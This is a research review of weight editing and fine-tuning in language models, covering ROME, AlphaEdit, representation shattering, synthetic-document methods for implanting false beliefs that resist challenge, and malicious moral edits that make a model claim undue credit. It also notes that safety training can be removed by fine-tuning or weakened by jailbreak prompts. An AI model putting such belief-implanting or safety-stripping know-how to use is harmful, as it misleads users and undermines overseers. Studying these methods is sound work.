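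Hu and colleagues calculated p for all pairs among 128 subjects, in models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most values of p were close to 0, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues expect that editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Larger models overlapped less. The pattern appeared only after adjusting for C, so the plain cosine similarity between two keys poorly predicts whether editing one will affect the other. These results cover only facts about named subjects. Moral judgments may well overlap more, because people condemn many different acts on the same grounds.

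Leaks from repeated edits add up, and Hu and colleagues regard this as the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. How fast they add up depends on their signs. If 100 edits each change some other reading by 0.02, the total change is typically about 0.2 when the signs are random but 2 when they are all the same. Corrections to unrelated facts are closer to the random case, while 100 similar moral judgments used to write a value into a model are closer to the case where all the signs are the same.

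The formula covers only the edited block's output. Later layers build further representations from that output. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) found that ROME edits also distorted a model's representations of things the edits did not target.

### Protecting chosen associations

ROME keeps the leak small on average. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead rule it out for associations chosen in advance. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to preserve. In practice, these come from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues construct a matrix P that removes from any update the part that would act on those keys, so that PK₀ = 0. For any update Δ,

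(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The preserved keys return the same values as before, however large the update is. AlphaEdit then solves for the update of the form ΔP that best produces the new values, while penalizing both the size of the update and changes to earlier edits.

To build P, Fang and colleagues find the directions orthogonal to every preserved key, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in a real model, so the researchers also include eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate.

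In the example, a developer who protects plagiarism can write only along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to plagiarism's key. Without the penalties, the update is (−2, 1.5), the same as in the third row of the table. Plagiarism stays at 1, and the unprotected promise goes to 2. If the developer also protects the promise, no direction is left, so the edit is impossible.

In general, an edit needs Pk* to be nonzero. Pk* is zero if the preserved keys span every dimension, or if the new key is a linear combination of preserved ones. If only a tenth of the new key's length lies outside the protected directions, the edit is possible, but the update has to be ten times as large as an unrestricted one, with larger effects on everything unprotected. The penalty on update size may then leave the edit incomplete.

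AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge by key, which limits what it can do for values. If the key comes from the last word of the subject, as in ROME, it is computed before the model processes the rest of the sentence. "Cheating on an exam is against the rules" and "cheating on an exam is dishonest" would then share a key, so protecting one from edits would also protect the other. The projection can keep an edit about cheating from affecting plagiarism, but separating the description of cheating from its evaluation depends on how the developer chooses v*.

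Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested whether the protection holds as edits accumulate. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases, as Fang and colleagues had reported. After 5,000 edits, the figure was 49%. Even at 2,000 edits, the model's score on neighbouring facts that should not have changed had fallen from 89% to 69%. This is possible because the guarantee covers only the sampled keys.

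Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the available directions may have filled up. P does not change as edits accumulate, but the penalty for disturbing earlier edits leaves later ones less freedom. The results do not fully fit this explanation. GPT-J, an older open model, fell to 48% after 5,000 edits but was back at 98% after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether that recovery was real. The method also did badly on Gemma-2-2B, where success reached only 45%. They attribute this to a step that rescales the output of each feed-forward block, so that a change to the weights no longer adds to the activation in the simple way the algebra requires.

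### How ordinary training distorts features

Training on examples does not avoid the problem. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only its output layer, the last set of weights, which turns features into an answer. They proved that when the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning the whole network can do worse on inputs unlike the training data.

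A network with three weights is enough to show why. Let

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is now a single output weight, and suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Earlier training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal. The output weight is new and starts at 0. Every training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the squared error is (vb₁ − 1)². Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

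dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁
db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v
db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast and their difference v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁² = v² + 1 gives v²(v² + 1) = 1, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272.

The network now gives the right answer for every input along x₁, but for the input (0, 1) it gives vb₂ = 0.786 instead of 1. If only v had been free to change, it would have reached 1 and the network would have been right everywhere. Instead, fine-tuning increased both v and b₁, so their product reached the target while v was still below 1. Fine-tuning left b₂ unchanged because no example used it.

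A check of the geometry could easily miss this. The weights (b₁, b₂) moved from (1, 1) to (1.272, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.993. But the answer along x₂ is 21% too low, because v fits only the feature's new response to x₁.

Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for networks of the form f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns the input into k features and v is a list of k output weights. Training never changes how B responds to directions that are missing from the training data. To do well in those directions, v would have to come close to its ideal value v*. But v and B change together, so a large change in v brings a large change in the features along the training directions, and the network then gets those wrong. If the new inputs are spread evenly over all directions, their average squared error L satisfies

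√L ≥ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε

Here θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and w* is the ideal weights for the network as a whole. φ measures how far the starting output layer v₀ is from the ideal one, v*, with φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid it. If ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

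Kumar and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. One network learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, and then had to classify brown bears and polar bears. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning the whole network averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for training only the output layer. Across ten tests on inputs unlike the training data, fine-tuning the whole network did worse, averaging 59.3% compared with 66.2%.

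The measured features fit the theory less closely. On the task with the bears, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images will move more, but in the linear model features do not move at all in directions absent from the training data.

### Training the output layer first

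The remedy is to train only the output layer until it fits, then train the whole network. In the example, v reaches 1 while b₁ is still 1. The error is then zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Stopping the first stage early still helps. If it stops at v = 0.9, full training ends with an answer of 0.954 along x₂, compared with 0.786 with no first stage.

In the image tests, this two-stage method averaged 85.7% on familiar inputs and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone. It also moved the bear classifier's features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. The proof behind it covers only perfect pretrained features, and in that case training the output layer alone already gives the right answer everywhere.

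The main theorem also makes demanding assumptions. The network is linear and learns by gradient flow on squared error, its pretrained features are close to ideal, its output layer starts from zero or random values, and the training data leave out directions that matter later. Kumar and colleagues tested cases where two of these assumptions fail. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning everything was more accurate on unfamiliar inputs than training only the output layer, by 71% to 66%. It was also more accurate, by 92.3% to 82.7%, when the new test images closely resembled the training images.

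The assumption about the output layer matters most for language models. A developer who fine-tunes one usually keeps its output layer, which already works, so φ may be small. Strengthening a value the model already has should then cause less distortion than in the theorem's worst cases.

Changing a value can still affect cases the training didn't cover. Suppose that in the crime novelists' assistant, x₁ stands for cruelty in fiction, x₂ for cruelty in real plans, and f(x) for how strongly the assistant objects. All three weights start at 1. The developer fine-tunes the assistant only on fiction, to lower its objection to fictional cruelty to 0.5. Since v and b₁ start equal, they stay equal, and both end at 0.707. The objection to real cruelty also falls to 0.707, although no training example included it. Training only the output layer would be worse here, since it would cut both objections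 to 0.5.

Setting b₁ to 0.5 by hand would leave the objection to real cruelty at 1, so in this case a direct edit does less damage than training. But a direct edit requires that the model have a separate weight for fiction and that the developer know which weight to change. A developer who doesn't know could instead add examples of real plans to the training data, with the target objection for those examples kept at 1. Fine-tuning can then fit the targets for both fiction and real plans exactly by lowering b₁ relative to b₂.

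## Experiments on small models whose internal structure is known

Algebra predicts that editing one association will change others, but not whether those changes are large enough to ruin a concept. This is hard to check in a large language model because nobody knows exactly how its concepts should be related. Some researchers therefore invent a small world with known rules, train a small model on it, and edit the model once its representations match that world.

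### A world of three rings

Nishi and colleagues built a world of this kind to study weight editing. It contains 2,048 entities in three circular orders, like guests who sit around one table at breakfast, lunch and dinner, in a new random order each time. In each order, eight relations link each entity to those one to four places away in either direction. The 24 relations give 49,152 facts, such as who sits two places clockwise from guest 5 at lunch.

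The model is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it has only two layers and 24 numbers per activation. Nishi and colleagues trained it to predict the next step in random walks through these facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in each order. It did equally well on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from their mirror images (if B sits clockwise of A, then A sits anticlockwise of B). It also chained two relations with 79% to 94% accuracy in combinations absent from the training data.

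These results suggest that the model had learned the circles themselves. As further evidence, its activations for the different entities form a ring in the right order after it reads an entity and a relation.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change one fact at a time. Corrective edits replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and counterfactual edits replaced a right answer with an entity one to four places away. Each edit changed a fact in one circle, and ROME was set to preserve the facts in a second circle but not those in the third.

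### Measuring the distortion

To measure how much an edit changes the geometry, Nishi and colleagues compare the distances between representations before and after it. Let D₀ be a table of the distances between all pairs of entities in the original model, and D* the same table for the edited model. The distortion is

R(D*) = ‖D* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

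Suppose A, B and C have representations at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances are 3 from A to B, 4 from A to C and 5 from B to C. Each appears twice in the table, so ‖D₀‖ = √(2 × (9 + 16 + 25)) = 10. If an edit moves C to (3, 4), the distance from A to C becomes 5 and the distance from B to C becomes 4. These two distances have each changed by 1, so ‖D* − D₀‖ = √(2 × (1 + 1)) = 2, and R(D*) = 0.2.

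R(D*) would also be 0.2 if A and B swapped places, even though the triangle would look the same. This is deliberate, because a ring with its entities in the wrong order no longer encodes the right facts. But the measure also counts some harmless changes as damage, such as doubling every distance, which gives a value of 1 although the shape is intact. It also misses some harmful changes. Rotating all the representations together gives a value of 0, although a read-out tuned to the old positions would fail.

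### What a single edit did

Correcting one fact with ROME lowered the model's recall by about 22 percentage points on average, in all three circles. Accuracy on chained relations fell by 30 to 32 points. The model lost more accuracy when an edit distorted the ring more, and the distortion, measured by R(D*), accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call this damage "representation shattering".

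The damage from counterfactual edits depended on how far they moved the answer. Moving it one place lowered recall by less than 2 points, but moving it two places lowered recall by 67. Nishi and colleagues repeated the edits with three later methods: MEMIT (which extends ROME to many facts at once), AlphaEdit, and a related editor called PMET. The table gives the average change in recall, in percentage points, for the circle that the editor neither changed nor tried to protect.

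| Editor | Corrective edit | Answer moved one place | Two places | Four places | R(D*) at two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −77.9 | 21.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −70.3 | 7.5 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −66.1 | 6.9 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −52.7 | 6.1 |

Corrective edits are consistent with everything else the model has learned, so they better isolate the harm caused by the editing method itself. The later editors reduced that harm from 22 points to between 2 and 7. They helped much less with counterfactual edits, where no seating plan could satisfy the new fact and all the old ones. If values behave like these facts, better editors should make it safer to strengthen a value that a model's inferences already support, but reversing such a value could still do serious damage.

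Oddly, correcting an error with ROME did more harm than moving a correct answer by one place. Perhaps some of the model's errors were many places from the correct answer, so correcting them required a larger move.

The formula for leaks from the previous section explains part of the effect of distance, since a bigger change to the stored value leaks proportionally more. But two places is only about twice as far as one, and with ROME R(D*) rose about twelvefold, from 1.8 to 21.9. A proportional leak can't account for that. (If these figures are plain ratios, even the one-place edit changed the distances by more than their original size, so it must have mostly stretched the ring. If they are percentages, it barely changed the ring. The comparison holds either way.)

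Nishi and colleagues regard varying the distance as close to intervening on the geometry. They take the results as strong but not conclusive evidence that distortion causes the loss of accuracy. However, a longer move also needs a larger change to the weights, which could reduce accuracy in other ways. R(D*) also matches the loss of accuracy less closely for the later editors. With MEMIT, increasing the distance from two places to four lowered recall by another 18 points, while R(D*) rose only from 7.5 to 7.7.

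The model also represents about 85 entities for every number in an activation. A large language model has far more room, so a single edit may do less harm there.

### Months and cities in larger models

Language models also represent some familiar concepts as rings. In Llama 3 8B, activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order at layer 19. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert false statements, such as that the month eight months after January is August (it is September). The false answers were one, two or three months too early. For each size of error, they made 36 edits, covering every starting month with gaps of eight, nine and ten months.

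The further the answers moved, the more the ring lost its shape. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions on many subjects, also gradually declined. Few of those questions could depend on the order of the months, so the edits had harmed much more than the model's knowledge of the calendar.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that the distorted ring lowered the score, since larger changes to the weights could have caused both the distortion and the lower score. A better test would compare these edits with edits to unrelated facts that change the weights by the same amount. The edits also didn't strictly require any distortion. When every answer was one month too early, the model could have produced them all by treating "eight months later" as "seven months later", and so on, without moving the months in the ring.

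The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, a non-transformer language model. The effect was much weaker for concepts that don't form a ring. Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, an older model, to place each of 25 European cities in the wrong country. Choosing the country furthest away in the model's representations caused only about 15% more distortion on average than choosing the nearest.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, explain how an edit that looks small can distort a large model. Activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others, so they divide the shift an edit causes in each direction by the typical spread of activations in that direction. A shift of 0.5 is negligible where the typical spread is 100, but it is five times the typical spread where that spread is 0.1. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,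 the spread along the widest direction was more than 100 million times the spread along the narrowest. They found that a single edit could often push activations beyond their normal range along many directions.

Ren and colleagues claim only that these directions are fragile, not that they carry meaning, so some of the distortion could be harmless. This distortion would barely affect R(D*), because distances depend mostly on the directions where activations vary most. *ManiEdit* (2026) starts from the shattering result and proposes an editor designed to move only the part of the geometry that holds the edited fact.

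### Fine-tuning a model that counts

An earlier study of training found much less damage. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small transformers whose abilities they already knew. They built some with Tracr, which turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly how those models worked. They trained others on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar.

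In the main experiment, a model learned to count how many times the letter "a" appears in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

If the model had rarely practised counting "b" before, it took this shortcut. It then did well only on new strings with the same pattern, and it quickly got worse at counting "a". The model still had the old ability, although its answers alone suggested that fine-tuning had destroyed it. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count "a" again and got worse at its new task. A probe could also read the number of "a"s from the model's activations. They use the word "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning had added.

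These results come mainly from fine-tuning at about a hundredth of the original training's learning rate (the size of each training step). Fine-tuning at a tenth of the original rate changed more of the model. Probes detected the old count less reliably where the model had relied on the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models to count "a". Models that had trained on counting "b" before fine-tuning needed only 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000, and a comparison model that had only learned to count "b" needed 4,500. The old ability had survived in the shortcut models too, but their advantage over the comparison model was modest.

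They found a similar pattern in small language models trained to write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In four of the six versions, the first round of fine-tuning worked badly, leaving twists in between 31% and 69% of stories. The other two make a fairer comparison because they started at 12%, the same as a control model that had never seen twists in its original training. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% and 44% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% for the control.

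If training in a value works the same way, the model's concepts would largely survive, but the value might be easy to remove. Jain and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a model's safety training. The value might also rest on the wrong concept. A model trained on honest answers that all happen to be blunt could learn bluntness plus a small correction, much as the counting model learned to count "a" and add one.

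*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) studies larger models, splitting each layer's output into what the original model would have produced from the same input and what fine-tuning added. Strengthening the added part by 25% in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. In seven open models, three kinds of prompt that get around safety training made the added part smaller relative to the rest. These results fit the idea of a wrapper but don't confirm it, because the same split is possible for any model and its fine-tuned version, even if the training completely changed the model's concepts.

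### Whether training is gentler than editing

The two studies measured different things, so together they do not establish that editing damages concepts while training leaves them intact. Nishi and colleagues measured distances and accuracy straight after an edit, whereas Jain and colleagues tested whether an old ability could be recovered. The counting model also lost accuracy on its original task, and it took pruning and probes to show that the ability was still there. If recovery is the test, even a ROME edit is superficial, because subtracting a single rank-one matrix restores the original model exactly.

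The tasks also differed. Moving an answer on a ring contradicts other facts about the same entity and its neighbours, whereas counting "b" does not conflict with counting "a". A fair comparison would use both methods to make the same change in the same model.

The studies show that one small change to the weights can disrupt representations throughout a model, that the disruption can grow with the distance the edit moves an answer, and that a model can stop using an ability without losing it. Neither study changed a model's values. Distance on a ring can be measured by counting the places an answer moves, but there is no agreed way to measure how far "cheating is creative" is from "cheating is dishonest".

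### Adding facts to a learned structure

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families, omitting who the fathers and mothers were in half of them. Some models inferred nearly all the missing facts, while others only memorised what they had seen. In the successful models, each family relation corresponded to a matrix, and swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave one that worked for "wife".

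Kim and colleagues then changed the identity of a woman's husband by fine-tuning part of a single layer on that one fact. Both kinds of model learned the new fact, but only those with the matrix structure also updated the facts that follow from it, such as who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is. These models also kept unrelated facts more accurately. Across models, the strength of the structure before the edit accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well the change spread (R² = 0.939).

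Writing a new fact into one layer does not necessarily cause damage, at least when the rest of the model's knowledge can adjust to it. The edits were fairly mild, since the new husband always had the same family name as the old one. They spread best when Kim and colleagues made them in layers 1 to 4, although the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. It may therefore be better to edit a concept in the layers where the model is still forming it than in those where it is easiest to read.

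Training does not always make use of a good structure either. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a small model on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities. The model was never given their coordinates, but its representations formed a map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on questions about them, mixed with some of the original data.

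The model could use the new cities in all seven tasks when it learned them through questions about angles, but only for distances when it learned them through questions about distances. Combining distance questions with another kind also gave worse results than using the better of the two kinds alone. Probes that could locate the real cities made errors nearly ten times as large for the new cities when the fine-tuning included distances. The new cities' location in the Atlantic didn't cause these errors, because a model trained with them from the start placed them as accurately as any others.

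Park describes these findings as correlational and does not know why distance questions behave this way. But the findings show that a model can learn something new in training without connecting it to what it already represents, even when the existing representations are well formed. A value taught through one narrow kind of task could end up isolated in the same way.

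## Editing facts and moral behaviour in the weights of language models

In early tests on full-sized language models, weight edits harmed abilities unrelated to the edited fact and often failed to carry over to other facts that followed from it.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the first problem in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They applied four editors, including ROME and MEMIT, to GPT-2 XL and two early Llama models, then tested the models on eight unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, summarising and dialogue. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as the edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, which adds to individual neurons linked to a fact, brought scores on every task to nearly zero, although it changed less than 1% of the weights. Gu and colleagues attribute the harm to the size of the changes, which they say made the models overfit the new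 facts. Their remedy keeps only the entries of an update that change the original weights most in relative terms and sets the rest to zero. It prevented much of the harm and kept more than 94% of the editing performance.

Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied the second problem, which they called the ripple effects of an edit. If an edit changes which club a footballer plays for, the model's answers about his league and manager should change too, but in edited models they often didn't.

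Later editors mostly improved on the first problem. AlphaEdit, with its protected directions, could make about 2,000 edits to a Llama model before the edits began to fail, though by then it had already damaged neighbouring facts. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) likewise warns that models cannot retain edited knowledge after thousands of edits. Protecting directions does little for ripple effects and could make them worse, because an editor that preserves old associations also preserves those that should change.

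### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made the closest direct comparison between editing a belief into a model and training the model on text. They measured "belief depth", which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example of the false belief |
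|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |

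Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The Kansas amendment lost in reality, but its description gave a winning margin of 52% to 48%, explained how rural turnout had decided the vote, and added that a six-week abortion ban followed.

Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of implanting each fact. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions the model reads before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke the fact's description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that assumed the false fact was true, then trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact totalled about 20 million tokens (words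 or pieces of words) and cost about $80 to generate.

### Using the belief and defending it

The first set of tests measured generality, or whether the model uses a fact when nobody asks about it. One of the egregious falsehoods was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

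Prompted models and document-trained models generally used their false facts in all three kinds of test, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Some false facts also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. They had often learned one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest.

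False beliefs instilled by training on documents held up better in robustness tests than those instilled by prompting. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that it had been defeated.

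In another test, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation. When the second model objected that such a narrow vote could hardly have changed the law at once, the document-trained model replied with details about turnout and court challenges. The prompted model conceded after a few rounds that its story was inconsistent. Slocum and colleagues also gave a document-trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically before answering, but it kept its false beliefs about as often as before. Models changed their position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

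Detailed contrary evidence worked better than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models often gave up the false one. But the original model gave up true beliefs about as readily when the search returned a false account, so this result may reflect how much models trust search results more than how deeply the false belief was implanted.

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to combine the two methods by training models on documents that follow from a list of facts in the system prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the false beliefs when someone challenged them over several turns.

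### What the probes found

A model might learn to repeat a claim while still representing it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on activations from layer 35 of each edited model, using 200 true and false statements on unrelated subjects. They then gave the probe pairs of answers to questions about the implanted fact. An implant counted as a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

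Prompting and document training both had high success rates by this measure, except on the most egregious facts. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model's original knowledge of the Kansas vote must still have been there, yet the probe's reading flipped. This kind of probe therefore seems to detect what the model treats as true in the current context, which may differ from what it would treat as true under pressure. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction to scrutinise beliefs, the probe's reading dropped more for prompted models than for document-trained ones.

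They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and included 20 other facts that they left alone. They then trained a new probe to find any direction in the layer 15 activations that separated the false facts from all the true ones. With thousands of dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate the training examples. So they trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

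This linear probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It could not distinguish genuine knowledge from any of the document-trained events dated after the model's training cutoff, or from three of the five dated before it.

The three earlier events are better evidence about overwriting, because the model had already read about what really happened. It had no contrary knowledge of the later events, so the documents had little to overwrite. It also found many of the false versions of those later events plausible before it was trained on the documents, partly because the true events were surprising.

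A probe's ability to detect an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more readable features, to break down the probe's direction. Some features concerned false statements and hypothetical scenarios, as one would expect if the model had doubts. Others concerned whether something was normal or unusual. The generated documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected their style. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, the probe could also use general signs of synthetic text, and it caught more of the earlier events.

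### Why documents did best

The variety of the training documents had the most effect on how broadly models used the fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others, but they were much worse at using the fact elsewhere. Varied documents make the model predict text about cakes in recipes, equipment manuals and news stories, and an update that helps in all of them has to change something those contexts share.

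The documents also had to agree with one another and state the false fact plainly, but they hardly needed to look authentic. Removing the names of well-known institutions made no difference, and a notice at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened only the egregious beliefs. Generated conversations worked as well as documents, provided the model trained on the user's turns as well as the assistant's. But when the training conversations included a system prompt telling the model to pretend that the false facts were true, the model did not believe them once the prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers.

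AlphaEdit had trouble because it links a subject to an object, as in "the capital of France is Rome", and the Kansas story doesn't fit that form. The claim "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is compact but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, the year and the subject of the vote identifies it, but the activation that AlphaEdit uses as its key then contains information about the whole phrase, so the edit attaches to the phrase instead of the amendment. Writing each claim in many different ways didn't consistently improve the results.

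The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to weight editing, since Slocum and colleagues used the editor on stories that it was not built to store. It is still a fair enough guide to editing values, because "be honest" has exceptions for fiction, poker and surprise parties, and is more like the Kansas story than a simple fact such as the capital of France.

One of their side experiments bears on whether small changes to the weights are bound to be shallow. They normally trained LoRA add-ons of rank 64. With rank-one add-ons, as simple as a ROME update, a single pass through the documents implanted the facts much less well, but ten passes recovered strong belief. So a change need not be complicated to implant a belief, if training on varied text has chosen it. (LoRA usually spreads such changes over many matrices, while AlphaEdit here changed one layer, so the number of places may matter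 too.)

Without precautions, document training made models bring up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It worked the drug into the plot when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Even on ordinary web text, the average difference between the trained model's activations and the original's carried information about the implanted subject. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each document with a tag that the model saw but wasn't trained to produce. The final models still mentioned their implanted facts somewhat more often than the original did.

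This is spillover, and the tests of belief depth would not have caught it. They measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact, not how much its other concepts have been damaged. In the gravity case, a model that believes the false law more deeply should score higher on these tests but also get more astronomy wrong.

### Facts that would not take

Document training worked worst on egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong. When they presented the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor document training produced much belief in the egregious falsehoods.

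Slocum and colleagues found that the plausibility of a false fact to the original model helped predict how successfully they could implant it. They measured plausibility as the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, and it accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports the same pattern in separate attempts to implant beliefs.

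The likely reason is that many other facts depend on a basic one. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year would be different unless something else kept it the same, and the description of the false world has to specify which. No set of documents can cover every such consequence, so the model keeps what it first learned about the rest, and a question that involves one of them can make it return to the old law. The model came to believe plausible facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while its belief in egregious ones kept improving up to 40,000. For one egregious fact, about comments in computer code, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained for just as long on only 2,000 distinct documents.

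The gravity model ended up with two accounts of gravity and used one or the other depending on the question. It failed to connect the two, which may be a milder fault than a broken concept, since the correct law was still available to it. There may also be no single law that the model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some earlier results and sees safety benefits in implanting false beliefs. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. On that view, the main difficulty in changing a model's beliefs is finding good measures of them.

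### Editing moral behaviour

Slocum and colleagues did not test values, but Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used some of the same kinds of tool to edit moral behaviour directly. Some of their edits change what a model would do in a situation. In one scenario, a student and their teammates are discussing who did what in a group project. A benevolent edit makes the model share the credit, and a malicious edit makes it exaggerate its own part. Other edits change how the model judges an action that someone else describes.

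Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, divided into three tiers. The first covers everyday social norms. The second covers fairly clear moral judgments, including the group project. The third covers dilemmas, such as a doctor whose patient's family asks for euthanasia. The benchmark counts refusing the family's request as the good action, which many people would dispute, so "moral accuracy" in the third tier partly measures agreement with the people who labelled the data.

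Huang and colleagues mainly compared ROME, a restricted form of fine-tuning called FT-M, and in-context editing, which puts the desired behaviour in the prompt without changing the weights. They tested all three on nine open models, but could use only in-context editing on 20 proprietary models. ROME and FT-M were highly effective at changing the targeted answer, whether to a more ethical or a more harmful one. Prompts were less reliable, and malicious prompts often failed on newer proprietary models. Among the open models, judgments about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit and judgments about duties the hardest.

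A single edit also shifted moral accuracy on scenarios it had not targeted. This happened across models and in all three tiers, and ROME and FT-M generally caused larger shifts than prompts did.

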